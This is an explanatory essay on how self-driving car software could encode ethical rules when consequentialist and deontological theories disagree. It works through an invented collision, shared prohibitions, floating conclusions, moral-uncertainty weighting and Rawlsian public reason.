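# Ethical rules for self-driving cars when consequentialist and deontological theories conflict

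## What the two theories ask of a self-driving car

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, and the car's ethical rules are the instructions in that software about how to treat people the car may endanger. Such a car will sometimes crash, however good its software is. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, the transportation researcher Noah Goodall (2014) describes a car stopped at a traffic signal, surrounded by queued vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car could not get out of the way even with perfect sensors and instant reactions.

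When a crash is imminent and a self-driving car still has more than one possible path, its software determines who is put at risk. A human driver makes that choice in a moment and under great stress, while a programmer makes it months or years ahead, with time to think about who will get hurt. The issue also arises in ordinary driving. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that a driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room is making an ethical decision, because any act that moves risk from one person to another involves ethics.

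Moral philosophers disagree about how to judge such choices, and two families of theory matter most here. Consequentialism holds that whether an action is right depends only on its results. Deontology holds that some actions are forbidden or required whatever their results. Neither is generally accepted, so several researchers look for prohibitions that people on both sides could accept, perhaps for different reasons.

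### How the software picks a path

Rules of this kind mostly act on the motion planner, the part of the software that works out where the car will be over the next few seconds. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, place it between perception, which gathers information about the surroundings, and control, which turns the chosen plan into steering angles and speeds. A common type of planner generates many trajectories, which are planned paths that include the car's speed at each moment. It discards those that the car could not physically follow or that would lead to a collision. It then scores the rest with a formula called a cost function and picks the trajectory with the lowest score. *RACP* (2024) describes the same sequence. Typical cost functions penalise dangerous trajectories, abrupt changes of direction or speed, and distance from the intended route, according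 to Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*. The planner repeats this cycle as the car moves, discarding most candidates. Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026), in *Waypoints Matter*, allowed their planner 4,000 candidates per request. When they spaced the target points evenly along the road, an average of 400 to 711 candidates were valid, depending on the spacing. Some starting positions had no valid candidates.

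This gives a designer two obvious places to put an ethical rule, either among the reasons for discarding a trajectory or inside the cost function. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) confirms that engineers still largely write ethical requirements as constraints, cost functions or decision rules. The discarding step corresponds loosely to deontology and the scoring step to consequentialism. The match is loose because a designer can give a forbidden act a high cost instead of ruling it out, but it explains why both theories appeal to engineers, since computers are good at following rules and finding the lowest number.

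### Consequentialism

The best-known consequentialist theory is utilitarianism. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. They thought an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, summed over everyone, than any other available act. This is a maximising view, on which "only the best is good enough", as Turri writes in *Satisficing*, and even an act that falls slightly short of the best is wrong.

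Satisficing consequentialists ask for less. They hold that an act is right if its results are good enough, which can leave an agent with several permissible options. Larry Alexander and Michael Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), doubt that anyone can set the level of "good enough" without being arbitrary. They add that the view seems to let people prevent good results for no reason once they have done enough.

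For rule consequentialists, an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have better results than the acceptance of any competing rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* illustrates the difference with a case called Transplant. Five patients will die unless each receives an organ, and a healthy man in for routine tests is a match for all five. If the surgeon can kill him in secret, the maximising calculation favours killing him, because five lives outweigh one. A rule consequentialist asks what would happen if people generally accepted a rule permitting this. Surgeons would misjudge some cases, patients would stay away from hospitals, and the results would be bad, so on this view the killing is wrong.

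Critics find it odd that other surgeons' mistakes should make this surgeon's act wrong when this surgeon is certain of the outcome. That objection applies less to a car manufacturer, because the same software runs in every car of a model, so deciding how to handle one kind of crash in practice sets a rule.

Consequentialists differ on whether to judge an act by its actual results or by those that were likely or foreseeable. Suppose that Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes, killing the teenager. If actual results count, Alice acted wrongly. Many consequentialists avoid that verdict by looking to likely or foreseeable results instead. A self-driving car can only predict the results of its actions, so any consequentialist formula in its planner has to use expected results. The formula usually measures risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by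 the harm it would do.

The other distinction is between a standard of rightness and a method of deciding. Most consequentialists offer their principle as a standard, and many think that people who tried to calculate the results of every act would often make mistakes and do worse than people who follow ordinary moral rules. So if cars that follow a few simple rules do less harm over millions of journeys than cars that try to compute the best outcome in every emergency, a consequentialist should prefer the cars that follow rules. Consequentialists and deontologists could therefore agree more than the textbook contrast suggests.

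### Deontology

Deontologists reject the killing in Transplant regardless of how many lives it would save. In their view, some choices are wrong no matter how good the results, even when breaking a prohibition once would stop other people from breaking it several times. They disagree about why. Some base the prohibition on the agent's duty not to intend or cause certain evils, while others base it on the victim's right not to have their body used for the benefit of others without consent.

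For an absolutist, the prohibition has no exceptions. Alexander and Moore connect this position with Immanuel Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Threshold deontologists accept the prohibition up to a point and judge by results beyond it. They may forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but permit it to save a thousand. This view does not strictly fit the phrase "whatever their results" in the definition of deontology, but it still forbids breaking the prohibition for ordinary gains. Some versions use a single fixed threshold, and others raise the threshold with the seriousness of the wrong.

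Threshold views avoid the disasters that absolutism permits, but nobody knows how to justify setting the threshold at, say, a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. A programmer who wants a car to behave like a threshold deontologist has to choose a number, even though philosophers can leave the question open.

Swerving often seems to break the prohibition on redirecting harm, that is, on steering a threat away from one person and onto another whom it did not threaten before. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and someone at a switch can send it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think that turning the trolley is permissible, and many deontologists agree. On one common account, the person at the switch only diverts an existing danger and does not create a new one. A rule that always forbids redirecting harm is therefore stricter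 than much of deontology.

It is also unclear how far the reasoning about the person at the switch carries over to a car. Fiona Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* starts with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital. Bob may not push a boulder out of his way if it will roll down a slope and crush someone. If the boulder is already rolling, he may drive on without stopping to block it with his car. In both cases the victim dies and Bob could save him only by giving up his own life, yet doing harm seems harder to justify than allowing it.

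Woollard argues that the distinction may apply differently or carry a different weight when the immediate agent is a machine. Much depends on whether the car counts as an agent at all, and on the conditions under which society allows such cars on the road. Some of this may be a matter of convention that people have yet to negotiate. A self-driving car also differs from the person at the switch because the car itself will hit somebody whichever way it goes.

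### Why neither theory has been enough on its own

The case against a purely consequentialist car begins with how to measure damage. Goodall considers the most obvious unit, money, using figures from the insurance industry. A car that minimised cost would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. In a severe crash, it would aim for the vehicle with the better safety rating. Given a choice of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet because, as Goodall explains in his book chapter, that rider is less likely to suffer costly brain damage. A car that minimised deaths would make the same choice, because the helmeted rider is also more likely to survive. Under either measure, the car would choose to hit people who had taken care of their own safety.

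The same logic applies to physical differences between people. Goodall cites crash statistics showing that a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old driver three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car with facial recognition could include these differences in its formula and steer towards the person more likely to survive. Goodall reasonably expects many people to find this disturbing.

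Consequentialists can reply that unfairness is itself a bad result, as several already hold in their theories of value. A rule consequentialist can add that riders who learn that cars steer toward helmeted riders may stop wearing helmets, which would make the practice bad even by its own measure. These are good replies, and the helmet example is a stronger objection to a crude formula than to consequentialism itself. But a designer who accepts them must then weigh unfairness against brain damage, and the theory does not specify their relative weights.

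A car that only follows rules fails in a different way. Goodall adapts the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to cars, so that a car may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A car that applied this law literally would not brake hard, even to avoid a collision, because sudden braking can give its occupants whiplash. It might not leave the driveway, since driving in traffic could hurt someone.

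No serious deontologist defends Asimov's law, and Asimov wrote it to show how such systems go wrong. Here the law contradicts itself, because a car that does not brake allows a worse injury through inaction. The example still illustrates a problem for anyone writing rules into software, because people apply a rule against harm with a great deal of unspoken common sense that a computer can't get from the text of the rule.

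Traffic law has the same defect. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Goodall cites, imagines a car that comes to a fallen branch on an otherwise empty road. A reasonable driver would cross the double yellow line to get around it, but a car that always obeyed the law would wait until someone cleared the branch.

More rules would cover more cases, but the list has no natural end. Goodall describes a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past, which will probably cause a severe crash with the bus but may avoid a crash entirely if the bus corrects its course. The right choice may depend on whether the bus is empty or carries three passengers, and on whether those passengers are children. A complete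 set of rules would need an answer for each case, and someone would need the authority to decide it.

Goodall's own proposal draws on both theories. The car would minimise overall damage, subject to widely accepted rules such as preferring property damage to injury and injury to death. If the rules conflicted or didn't cover a situation, the car would brake and evade. Goodall expects automated driving to need a combination of theories, and he notes a precedent in radiation protection, where regulators try to optimise overall exposure while also limiting each individual's dose.

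Like philosophers, the public has not settled on one theory. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which trains a driving module under a utilitarian rule and under a Kantian one, cites evidence that people favour utilitarian outcomes in the abstract but resist them when they or their families would be harmed. A manufacturer that chose one theory outright would be selling many customers a car that follows principles they reject, at least when they are riding in it.

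### An invented collision

A hypothetical collision with invented numbers shows how much the two theories can differ on a single decision. A pedestrian steps into the road in front of a self-driving car with one passenger. The car cannot stop in time, and every available manoeuvre carries some chance of hitting someone. Harm is scored from 0 (no injury) to 1 (death), and risk is the probability of the collision multiplied by the harm.

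| Manoeuvre | Who is at risk | Probability | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | The pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B. Swerve left over a double line into an oncoming car | The oncoming driver and the car's own passenger | 0.5 | 0.2 each | 0.20 in total |
| C. Swerve right onto the pavement | A bystander | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| D. Do not brake | The pedestrian | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

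Both swerves miss the pedestrian. Braking in lane probably does not, but it slows the car enough to reduce the harm from 0.9 to 0.5. In B, each of the two people faces a risk of 0.10, and the table gives the sum of these risks, which is the figure a utilitarian would use.

A car that minimises total risk chooses C and drives onto the pavement, though the risk of C is only 0.02 lower than that of B. If the software put the chance of hitting the bystander at 0.35 instead of 0.3, the risk of C would rise to 0.21 and the car would swerve into the oncoming traffic instead. The calculation leaves out the fact that neither the bystander nor the oncoming driver was in danger until the car turned.

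Suppose the car follows two rules and calculates nothing. The first, "brake for a person ahead", excludes D. The second, "do not redirect harm", excludes C, because the bystander was safe before the swerve, and B for the same reason. A deontologist who would turn the trolley might want a milder second rule, but that permission covers only moving a threat from many people to fewer, and neither swerve does that. That leaves A, in which the car brakes in its lane and probably hits the pedestrian, at two and a half times the risk of C.

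## Finding the prohibitions that competing theories share

In the invented collision, a car that minimises total risk drives onto the pavement, while a car that follows the two rules brakes in its lane and probably hits the pedestrian. Neither car would carry on without braking. A designer who would rather not choose between the theories can start by looking for other actions like this that both forbid.

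In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) call on moral philosophers to develop a minimal theory for machines instead of a general account of right and wrong. They ask which considered judgments a given kind of machine needs. These are common-sense agreements, such as that murder is bad except in exceptional circumstances. One way to look for that minimum is to compare the verdicts of rival theories. This is related to John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people agree on political principles although their wider moral doctrines differ, but here the agreement sought is on particular actions.

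### Comparing verdicts

The comparison requires classifying each available action as permitted or forbidden under each theory. F<sub>C</sub> is the set of actions that consequentialism forbids, and F<sub>D</sub> is the set that deontology forbids. The intersection, F<sub>C</sub> ∩ F<sub>D</sub>, contains the actions that both theories forbid, and the union, F<sub>C</sub> ∪ F<sub>D</sub>, contains every action that at least one of them forbids.

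| Manoeuvre | Total risk | Maximising consequentialism | The two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.45 | Forbids | Permits |
| B. Swerve into the oncoming car | 0.20 | Forbids | Forbids |
| C. Swerve onto the pavement | 0.18 | Permits | Forbids |
| D. Do not brake | 0.90 | Forbids | Forbids |

If the designer forbids only what both theories forbid, the car can't use B or D but can use A or C. If the designer allows only what both theories permit, the car has no options, because at least one theory forbids each manoeuvre. The designer can also choose a policy between these two. It always forbids B and D, and it allows the contested manoeuvres, A and C, only if the car has no option that both theories permit. That is the case in this collision, so the designer needs another way to decide between A and C.

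The lenient policy always leaves the car at least one option, because maximising consequentialism always permits the best available action, however bad that is. The strict policy can rule out every option, and it gets harder to satisfy as the designer adds theories. Each new theory can only lengthen the list of actions that at least one theory forbids and shorten the list that all of them forbid.

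The guarantee weakens the deontologist's prohibitions, though. A maximising theory forbids everything except the best option, so the options that both theories forbid are just those the deontologist forbids, minus the best one. "Do not redirect harm" becomes "do not redirect harm unless that gives the lowest total risk", which few deontologists would recognise as their prohibition. In a planner with several hundred candidate trajectories, the maximiser would normally forbid all but one, including many that are only trivially worse than the best.

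### Which consequentialism, and which deontology

The prohibition on B depends on such a trivial difference, because B's risk is only 0.02 higher than C's. A slightly higher estimate of the danger to the bystander would make B the best option and put C on the shared list instead of B.

Consequentialists have reasons to be less exacting. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that utilitarians assume a single number can represent the value of an outcome.

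*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* notes that a trip to Hawaii is clearly worth more than an apple, but that nobody can say how much more. The same is true of the harm scores in the collision, where a difference of 0.02 means very little.

If consequentialism accepts any option whose risk is within 0.05 of the best, it permits B as well as C and forbids only A and D, so D becomes the only shared prohibition. The figure of 0.05 is arbitrary, which is the complaint Alexander and Moore make about every standard of "good enough". But any tolerance from 0.02 up to 0.72 takes B off the shared list and leaves D on it.

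The deontological theory can also vary. A threshold deontologist might allow the car to redirect harm if that at least halves the total risk. Braking in lane carries a risk of 0.45, and both swerves cut this by at least half, so this deontologist forbids only D.

| Consequentialism permits | Deontology on redirecting harm | Both forbid | Both permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best option | Never | B, D | None |
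| Options within 0.05 of the best | Never | D | None |
| Only the best option | If it at least halves the risk | D | C |
| Options within 0.05 of the best | If it at least halves the risk | D | B, C |

With the threshold, the two theories also have an option they both permit, which they did not have with the tolerance alone. A designer could therefore produce agreement on C just by choosing a version of deontology that yields it. Anyone who claims that both theories support a rule should say which versions they consulted and why they chose them.

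The overlap also depends on how the designer describes the actions. Kant's test applies to an agent's maxim, the principle the agent acts on, and critics have long pointed out that one act can fit many maxims. Manoeuvre A can be described as "braking for the person ahead" or as "hitting a person whom the car could have missed". A deontologist who forbids acts that fit the second description forbids A, which leaves no permitted manoeuvre.

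The list of options matters as much as their descriptions. Suppose the planner had found a fifth manoeuvre, braking hard while steering to the edge of the lane, with a risk of 0.15 to the pedestrian and none to anyone else. The maximiser would permit only this manoeuvre, and the two rules would also permit it, so the conflict would disappear without a change to either theory. Some apparent moral conflicts may arise only because the planner considered too few trajectories.

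However, comparing more options takes longer. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Thirty ingredients make more than a billion possible salads, and someone who wants the best one has to consider every combination. Stenseke finds that most problems moral theories pose become unmanageable for a computer in a similar way, especially if it has to find the optimal answer. A real car would therefore compare approximations of what the theories forbid.

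### Agreement for conflicting reasons

Both theories forbid B, but for conflicting reasons. The consequentialist thinks the car should have gone onto the pavement, and the deontologist thinks it should have stayed in its lane. Logicians have studied whether to rely on this kind of agreement.

Default rules allow a reasoner to draw a conclusion as long as it is consistent with what the reasoner knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the term to the computer scientist Ray Reiter's work of 1980. Defaults can conflict. In a standard example, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be doves about military force and Republicans tend to be hawks, so the defaults lead to two incompatible but internally coherent sets of beliefs, which logicians call extensions. If doves and hawks both count as politically extreme, then both extensions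 include the belief that Nixon is politically extreme. This belief is a floating conclusion, which means that every extension supports it, but only through different arguments.

A cautious reasoner could accept only the arguments that appear in every extension, in which case nothing follows about Nixon's extremism. Or the reasoner could accept every conclusion that appears in all the extensions, even if the arguments for it differ. Forbidding what both moral theories forbid is a version of the second policy, because it depends only on the theories' verdicts, not their reasons.

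Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, argues that a cautious reasoner may reject the second policy. He imagines that his parents are dying, each with half a million dollars, and that he must decide whether to put down a large deposit on a yacht. His brother writes that their father is leaving his money to the brother, but their mother is leaving hers to Horty. His sister writes that their mother is leaving her money to the sister, but their father is leaving his to Horty. Both siblings have always been reliable, and both letters imply that Horty will inherit half a million dollars. But at least one letter must be wrong, and if one can be wrong, so can both. The father may be leaving his money to the brother and the mother hers to the sister, in which case Horty would inherit nothing.

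Horty suggests a test in which only the brother has written at first. If the sister's later letter should lower Horty's confidence that he will inherit, then a floating conclusion is less secure than one that rests on a single unopposed argument. The prohibition on B does badly on this test. A deontologist who hears that consequentialists also condemn B, but only because the car should have endangered the bystander instead, has little reason to be more confident that B is wrong.

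The prohibition on D is much more secure because both sides can accept the argument for it, which is that D is worse than A for the pedestrian and no better for anyone else. This also explains why D stayed on the shared list through every change of version, while B dropped off at the first change.

Horty also points out that the usual view assumes one of the extensions must be correct, in which case anything they all support must be true. A sceptic need not accept that any of them is correct. A designer who trusts the overlap between consequentialism and deontology because one of them must be right is making the same kind of assumption. A virtue ethicist, for example, would reject the assumption that one of those two theories must be right.

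Other logicians defend floating conclusions. Prakken replies in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* that Horty's examples contain hidden information, such as the fact that contradictory testimony makes both witnesses less credible. Without such information, the inference looks sound. For example, Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, but has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Both the Dutch and Norwegians tend to like ice skating, so he probably does too.

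Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, turn this into a policy. They accept a floating conclusion by default, but reject it if the conflicting claims have a plausible compromise and the conclusion does not follow from that compromise. A Quaker Republican such as Nixon may well hold moderate views on military force, so they don't conclude that he is extreme. They also reject a floating conclusion if the conflict discredits the sources altogether, as when one witness says that Peter killed the victim with a knife and another says that he used a gun.

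Under the first of these standards, the designer should not rely on the prohibition on B. Threshold deontology is a plausible compromise between the two theories, and the version in the table permits B but forbids D. It is harder to say whether centuries of disagreement among philosophers also discredit both theories as sources.

Sometimes a society decides whether to accept a floating conclusion, which is one that conflicting arguments all support. Schuster and colleagues describe a man whom the police stop with stolen jewellery in his car. He either stole it or bought stolen goods, and both are crimes. German law allows a court to convict him of the lesser offence, while Dutch law requires evidence of which crime he committed. A road authority could likewise ban a manoeuvre because it is wrong on every reasonable view, without settling why it is wrong.

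Yoo (2023), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective*, applies floating conclusions to self-driving cars. Yoo proposes two types of car, one that prioritizes people outside it and one that prioritizes its passengers. Despite their conflicting priorities, both types would brake in a straight line in a dilemma. Yoo relies on Rebecca Davnall's 2020 argument that swerving is less predictable than an emergency stop and leads to impacts at higher speed.

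If Davnall is right about the physics, this is a sensible rule. It is also more secure than a typical floating conclusion, because both types of car can reach it through the same argument about vehicle dynamics. If the physics is different, the two types may not agree. In the invented collision, a car that minimised risk to people outside it would choose B, which puts a risk of only 0.10 on the oncoming driver. A car that considered only its passenger would reject B and have no preference among the other three options. The two types would agree on nothing, and neither would have a clear reason to brake in a straight line.

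### Arguments that the theories converge

Some philosophers think the agreement between consequentialism and deontology is more than coincidence. R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), distinguished two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, and feel bad about breaking them. At the critical level, they work out which principles to adopt and what to do when principles conflict. Hare held that critical thinking is utilitarian. An "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could do all its thinking at the critical level, but ordinary people are short of time and information and tend to favour themselves, so they usually do better sticking to their principles. On this view, a good utilitarian behaves much like a deontologist most of the time.

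Bernard Williams objected that people cannot keep the two levels apart, because someone who sincerely feels bound by a promise cannot also regard that feeling as a useful device. The objection has less force for a car, which has no convictions to undermine. Engineers can do the critical thinking in advance and give the car the resulting principles.

The agreement still depends on facts that can change. Suppose the car sometimes mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. When the pedestrian is real, swerving onto the pavement instead of braking lowers the total risk by 0.27, from 0.45 to 0.18. When the pedestrian is a shadow, swerving adds a risk of 0.18, while braking adds almost none. If more than 60 per cent of such alarms are false, a fleet that never swerves onto the pavement therefore does less harm, and Hare's utilitarian would endorse the deontologist's rule. If better sensors brought false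 alarms below that level, the utilitarian would lose this reason for the rule, but the deontologist's reason would remain.

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) defends a more ambitious kind of convergence. His Triple Theory holds that an act is wrong just when it breaks a principle that meets three conditions. The first, from rule consequentialism, is that the principle's general acceptance would make things go best. The second, Parfit's version of Kant's test, is that it is one of the only principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. The third, from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, is that nobody could reasonably reject it. Parfit compared the three traditions to climbers going up the same mountain on different sides.

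Parfit's main argument starts from a revised version of Kant's ethics, which says that everyone should follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. Parfit claims that everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best, even people who would lose by them, because the impartial reasons for them are strong enough. He also claims that no significantly different principles pass this test. If both claims are true, Kantians should accept the same principles as rule consequentialists.

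Parfit's argument requires that even the bystander on the pavement, who loses, could rationally will a principle that lets cars steer towards bystanders whenever this lowers the total risk. This is open to doubt. Parfit claims only that willing it would not be irrational, which is weaker than claiming that the bystander ought to will it. But many Kantians would say that the bystander's right not to be used or endangered in this way doesn't depend on the total risk. Susan Wolf, whose reply Parfit published alongside his argument, doubted that the traditions converge. She thought that they respond to different values, and that combining them loses some of what Kantians care about in personal autonomy.

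Even if Parfit is right, his Triple Theory gives a designer limited help. It incorporates rule consequentialism, so a consequentialist who judges each act separately can still disagree. It also leaves open which principles would make things go best, so the choice between A and C would still depend on matters such as the rate of false alarms.

### Ordinary driving and collisions

The BBC Science Focus article *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* notes that consequentialist and deontological theories agree in most common situations but sometimes differ. The most damaging objection to shared prohibitions is that they cover situations where nobody needs guidance, since the theories disagree in the emergencies for which people wanted rules.

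Surveys of philosophers fit this pattern. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read two short stories about driving. In one, a parent taking a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive and either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. The driver's character, obedience to traffic rules and the outcome all affected how acceptable respondents found the behaviour. Respondents' own ethical leanings made no detectable difference to how much each factor counted.

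Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, overstated the findings when he told NC State (2025) that utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists "all reached the same conclusions" about driving. The researchers classified only 37 respondents as deontologists, so they could easily have missed a real difference, and nobody in the stories had to choose between two people's lives.

In a larger study, *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) had 457 professional ethicists judge everyday traffic scenes, some in writing and some as video clips, and again found that they tended to agree despite holding different theories. But the driver's character influenced their judgments more consistently than rule-keeping or consequences did. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car's driving style could stand in for character. Even so, a motion planner can make little use of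 agreement that a caring parent is better than an abusive one.

The theories agree on everyday cases because the option with the best results in ordinary traffic, such as stopping at a red light, usually breaks no prohibition. But in the invented collision, the options with the lowest risk all endanger someone who was safe.

Consequentialist and deontological theories can conflict even in ordinary driving. Drivers constantly shift small risks from one person to another, as in Goodall's example of overtaking a cyclist. A deontologist who forbade every such transfer would have to forbid most driving. Agreement about ordinary traffic therefore requires deontologists to tolerate small risks, and they could still disagree with consequentialists about how small those risks must be.

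A typical collision, however, may divide the theories less than the example does. If Davnall is right that braking in a straight line is usually safest, a typical emergency has an option that satisfies both theories, and the example is an exception. Even in the example, the theories agree that the car must brake, and a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian is a more realistic danger than one that picks the wrong victim. Shared rules for ordinary driving can also prevent emergencies. Both theories can forbid a car to approach a busy crossing too fast to stop, and the car in the example would have stopped if it had been driving slowly enough.

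The objection is therefore right that overlap cannot settle the choice between A and C, but overlap is still of some use in collisions.

### Weighting the theories instead

Someone who wants an answer in every case can weigh the theories against each other. This approach starts from moral uncertainty, which *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) defines, following William MacAskill and colleagues, as uncertainty about moral questions that does not come from uncertainty about facts. A designer could know every probability in the collision and still not know whether C is wrong. The paper also repeats Kyle Bogosian's arguments that moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and that a machine built on any one of so many competing theories is unlikely to be right.

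Following the theory that seems most probable can mean choosing an action that is only slightly better under that theory but much worse under the others, as the page *Moral uncertainty* on the forum LessWrong points out. The page instead favours the action with the highest expected moral value. To find it, the designer multiplies the value each theory gives an action by how probable the designer thinks the theory is, then adds up the results. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim argued for this approach to self-driving cars in *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017).

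Suppose the designer assigns each theory a probability of one half. Under consequentialism, a manoeuvre's value is minus its total risk. Under deontology, its value is zero if it is permitted and −k if it is forbidden. Averaging the two values gives −0.225 for braking in lane and −0.09 − k/2 for swerving onto the pavement, so the car swerves if k is less than 0.27 and brakes if k is more.

Neither theory provides a value for k, because consequentialism has no measure of how bad it is to break a deontological rule, and deontology does not express its prohibitions in units of collision risk. Sceptics conclude that the calculation is meaningless. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney offers the modest answer of looking for classes of theories that share principles strong enough to support a comparison. Unlike an absolutist, a threshold deontologist who permits redirecting harm when it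 halves the risk has already said something about how to weigh the prohibition against the risk.

Absolutism causes a further problem. If breaking a prohibition is infinitely bad, then k is infinite, and even a tiny credence in absolutism outweighs every consideration from the other theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this problem as "fanaticism" in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

Forbidding only what both theories forbid requires no comparison of values across theories. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that several other methods that avoid such comparisons have a serious flaw. Following one's favourite theory can lead, over a sequence of choices, to a result that has lower expected moral value than some alternative according to every theory in which one has any credence. The Borda rule, which scores options by their rank within each theory, has the same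 problem. This criticism does not directly apply to forbidding what both theories forbid, but a designer who does so still needs a way to choose among the remaining options, and that method could have the same flaw.

Weighting can also favour an action that both theories forbid. Suppose the deontologist regards endangering the oncoming driver, who is protected by a car, as a much smaller wrong than endangering the bystander. If we give each theory a credence of one half, the scores might be as follows.

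| Manoeuvre | Consequentialist value | Deontological value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | −0.45 | 0 | −0.225 |
| B. Swerve into the oncoming car | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.125 |
| C. Swerve onto the pavement | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.240 |
| D. Do not brake | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.600 |

B wins, although it is not the best option under either theory. It scores close to the best under both, while each theory's best option scores badly under the other. A designer who first removed every option that both theories forbid would have removed B before weighing anything. Under the more tolerant consequentialism, which accepts any option within 0.05 of the best, this first step removes only D, so B remains.

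## Shared rules as political agreement, and the official codes

Whether designers compare moral theories or weigh them, their choices affect people who had no say, such as a pedestrian who has never ridden in a self-driving car. New America's *Autonomous Vehicles Ethics & Law* (2016) was an early attempt to find an overlapping consensus among philosophers, lawyers and manufacturers. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021), Brändle and Schmidt explain why a society needs such a consensus and how it could reach one.

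Their argument starts from the rights to life and bodily integrity, which the rules for a self-driving car affect because the car exposes its passengers and other road users to injury and death. A liberal democracy has to protect those rights, so it must regulate the cars. Regulation limits what engineers, firms and travellers may do, so the state must justify it to all of them.

The difficulty is that people who think freely arrive at reasonable but incompatible religious and philosophical doctrines, a condition Rawls called reasonable pluralism. No single doctrine will win everyone over. A government that defended its rules on utilitarian grounds alone would give its Kantian citizens no reason to accept them. If every car on the market followed those rules, Kantians might feel unable to use one, and they would lose access to much of the transport system as society came to depend on the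 cars.

### Social choice or moral argument

Brändle and Schmidt take a position between those of two other philosophers. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that moral philosophy is the wrong tool because it concerns individual conduct, while rules for cars are a social choice among people who disagree. Himmelreich thinks the cars pose "primarily a political problem, not a moral one", and that the solution is some kind of compromise. Geoff Keeling replied in 2020 that a community can choose immoral principles, and there would still be a moral reason to reject them. Keeling added that if killing is morally different from letting die, that is a reason for the software to reflect the difference.

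Each position faces a difficulty. If acceptance is all that matters, Himmelreich cannot object to a majority that wants cars to hit cyclists rather than motorists, although Brändle and Schmidt admit that Himmelreich may not be making so strong a claim. Keeling can object, but has to say by what standard the majority is wrong, and a standard taken from Kant or Mill brings back the problem of reasonable pluralism.

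Brändle and Schmidt propose to start from moral commitments that citizens already share. This excludes any rule that conflicts with those commitments, even if it wins a vote, and any rule whose supporting argument, however brilliant, needs a premise that only utilitarians believe.

### Public reason and full reflective equilibrium

Two terms from Rawls describe the method. Public reason is the practice of justifying important laws only by premises that every reasonable citizen shares. Full reflective equilibrium is the result of organising those shared premises into the most plausible system available. One person can reach a "wide" reflective equilibrium alone, by adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together. It becomes "full" only if all reasonable citizens share both the starting and the final commitments.

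The work has four steps. Researchers first find out which commitments people actually share, which takes sociology as well as philosophy. They then collect the commitments that bear on driving and look for conflicts, such as between the right to travel and the conviction that nobody may impose a serious health risk on others. Next they resolve the conflicts in different ways to produce several candidate systems, and any commitment can be revised in the process. Finally they choose the system that is most plausible as a whole. A rule for cars is acceptable if it belongs to that system, though new experience can give reason to reconsider.

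Brändle and Schmidt give an example of the kind of reasons people would use to reach political agreement on shared rules. A car moves away from a cyclist, which raises its own risk of hitting an object. One reason for the manoeuvre is that it reduces harm, since the cyclist would suffer worse injuries than the passenger. Another is fairness, since the person in the fast, heavy car created the danger. A consequentialist can accept the first reason and a deontologist the second. Seeking political agreement differs from listing the actions that both theories forbid, because people discuss the reasons themselves and can use them to argue for or against other rules.

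They give two arguments for this effort. The first is stability. Citizens have their own reasons to keep a rule that fits their convictions about justice, while a compromise between rival groups lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Engineers and manufacturers also need rules that will not change with each government. The second is political autonomy, since people are in a sense governing themselves when they follow a rule they could have reached by reflecting on their own beliefs.

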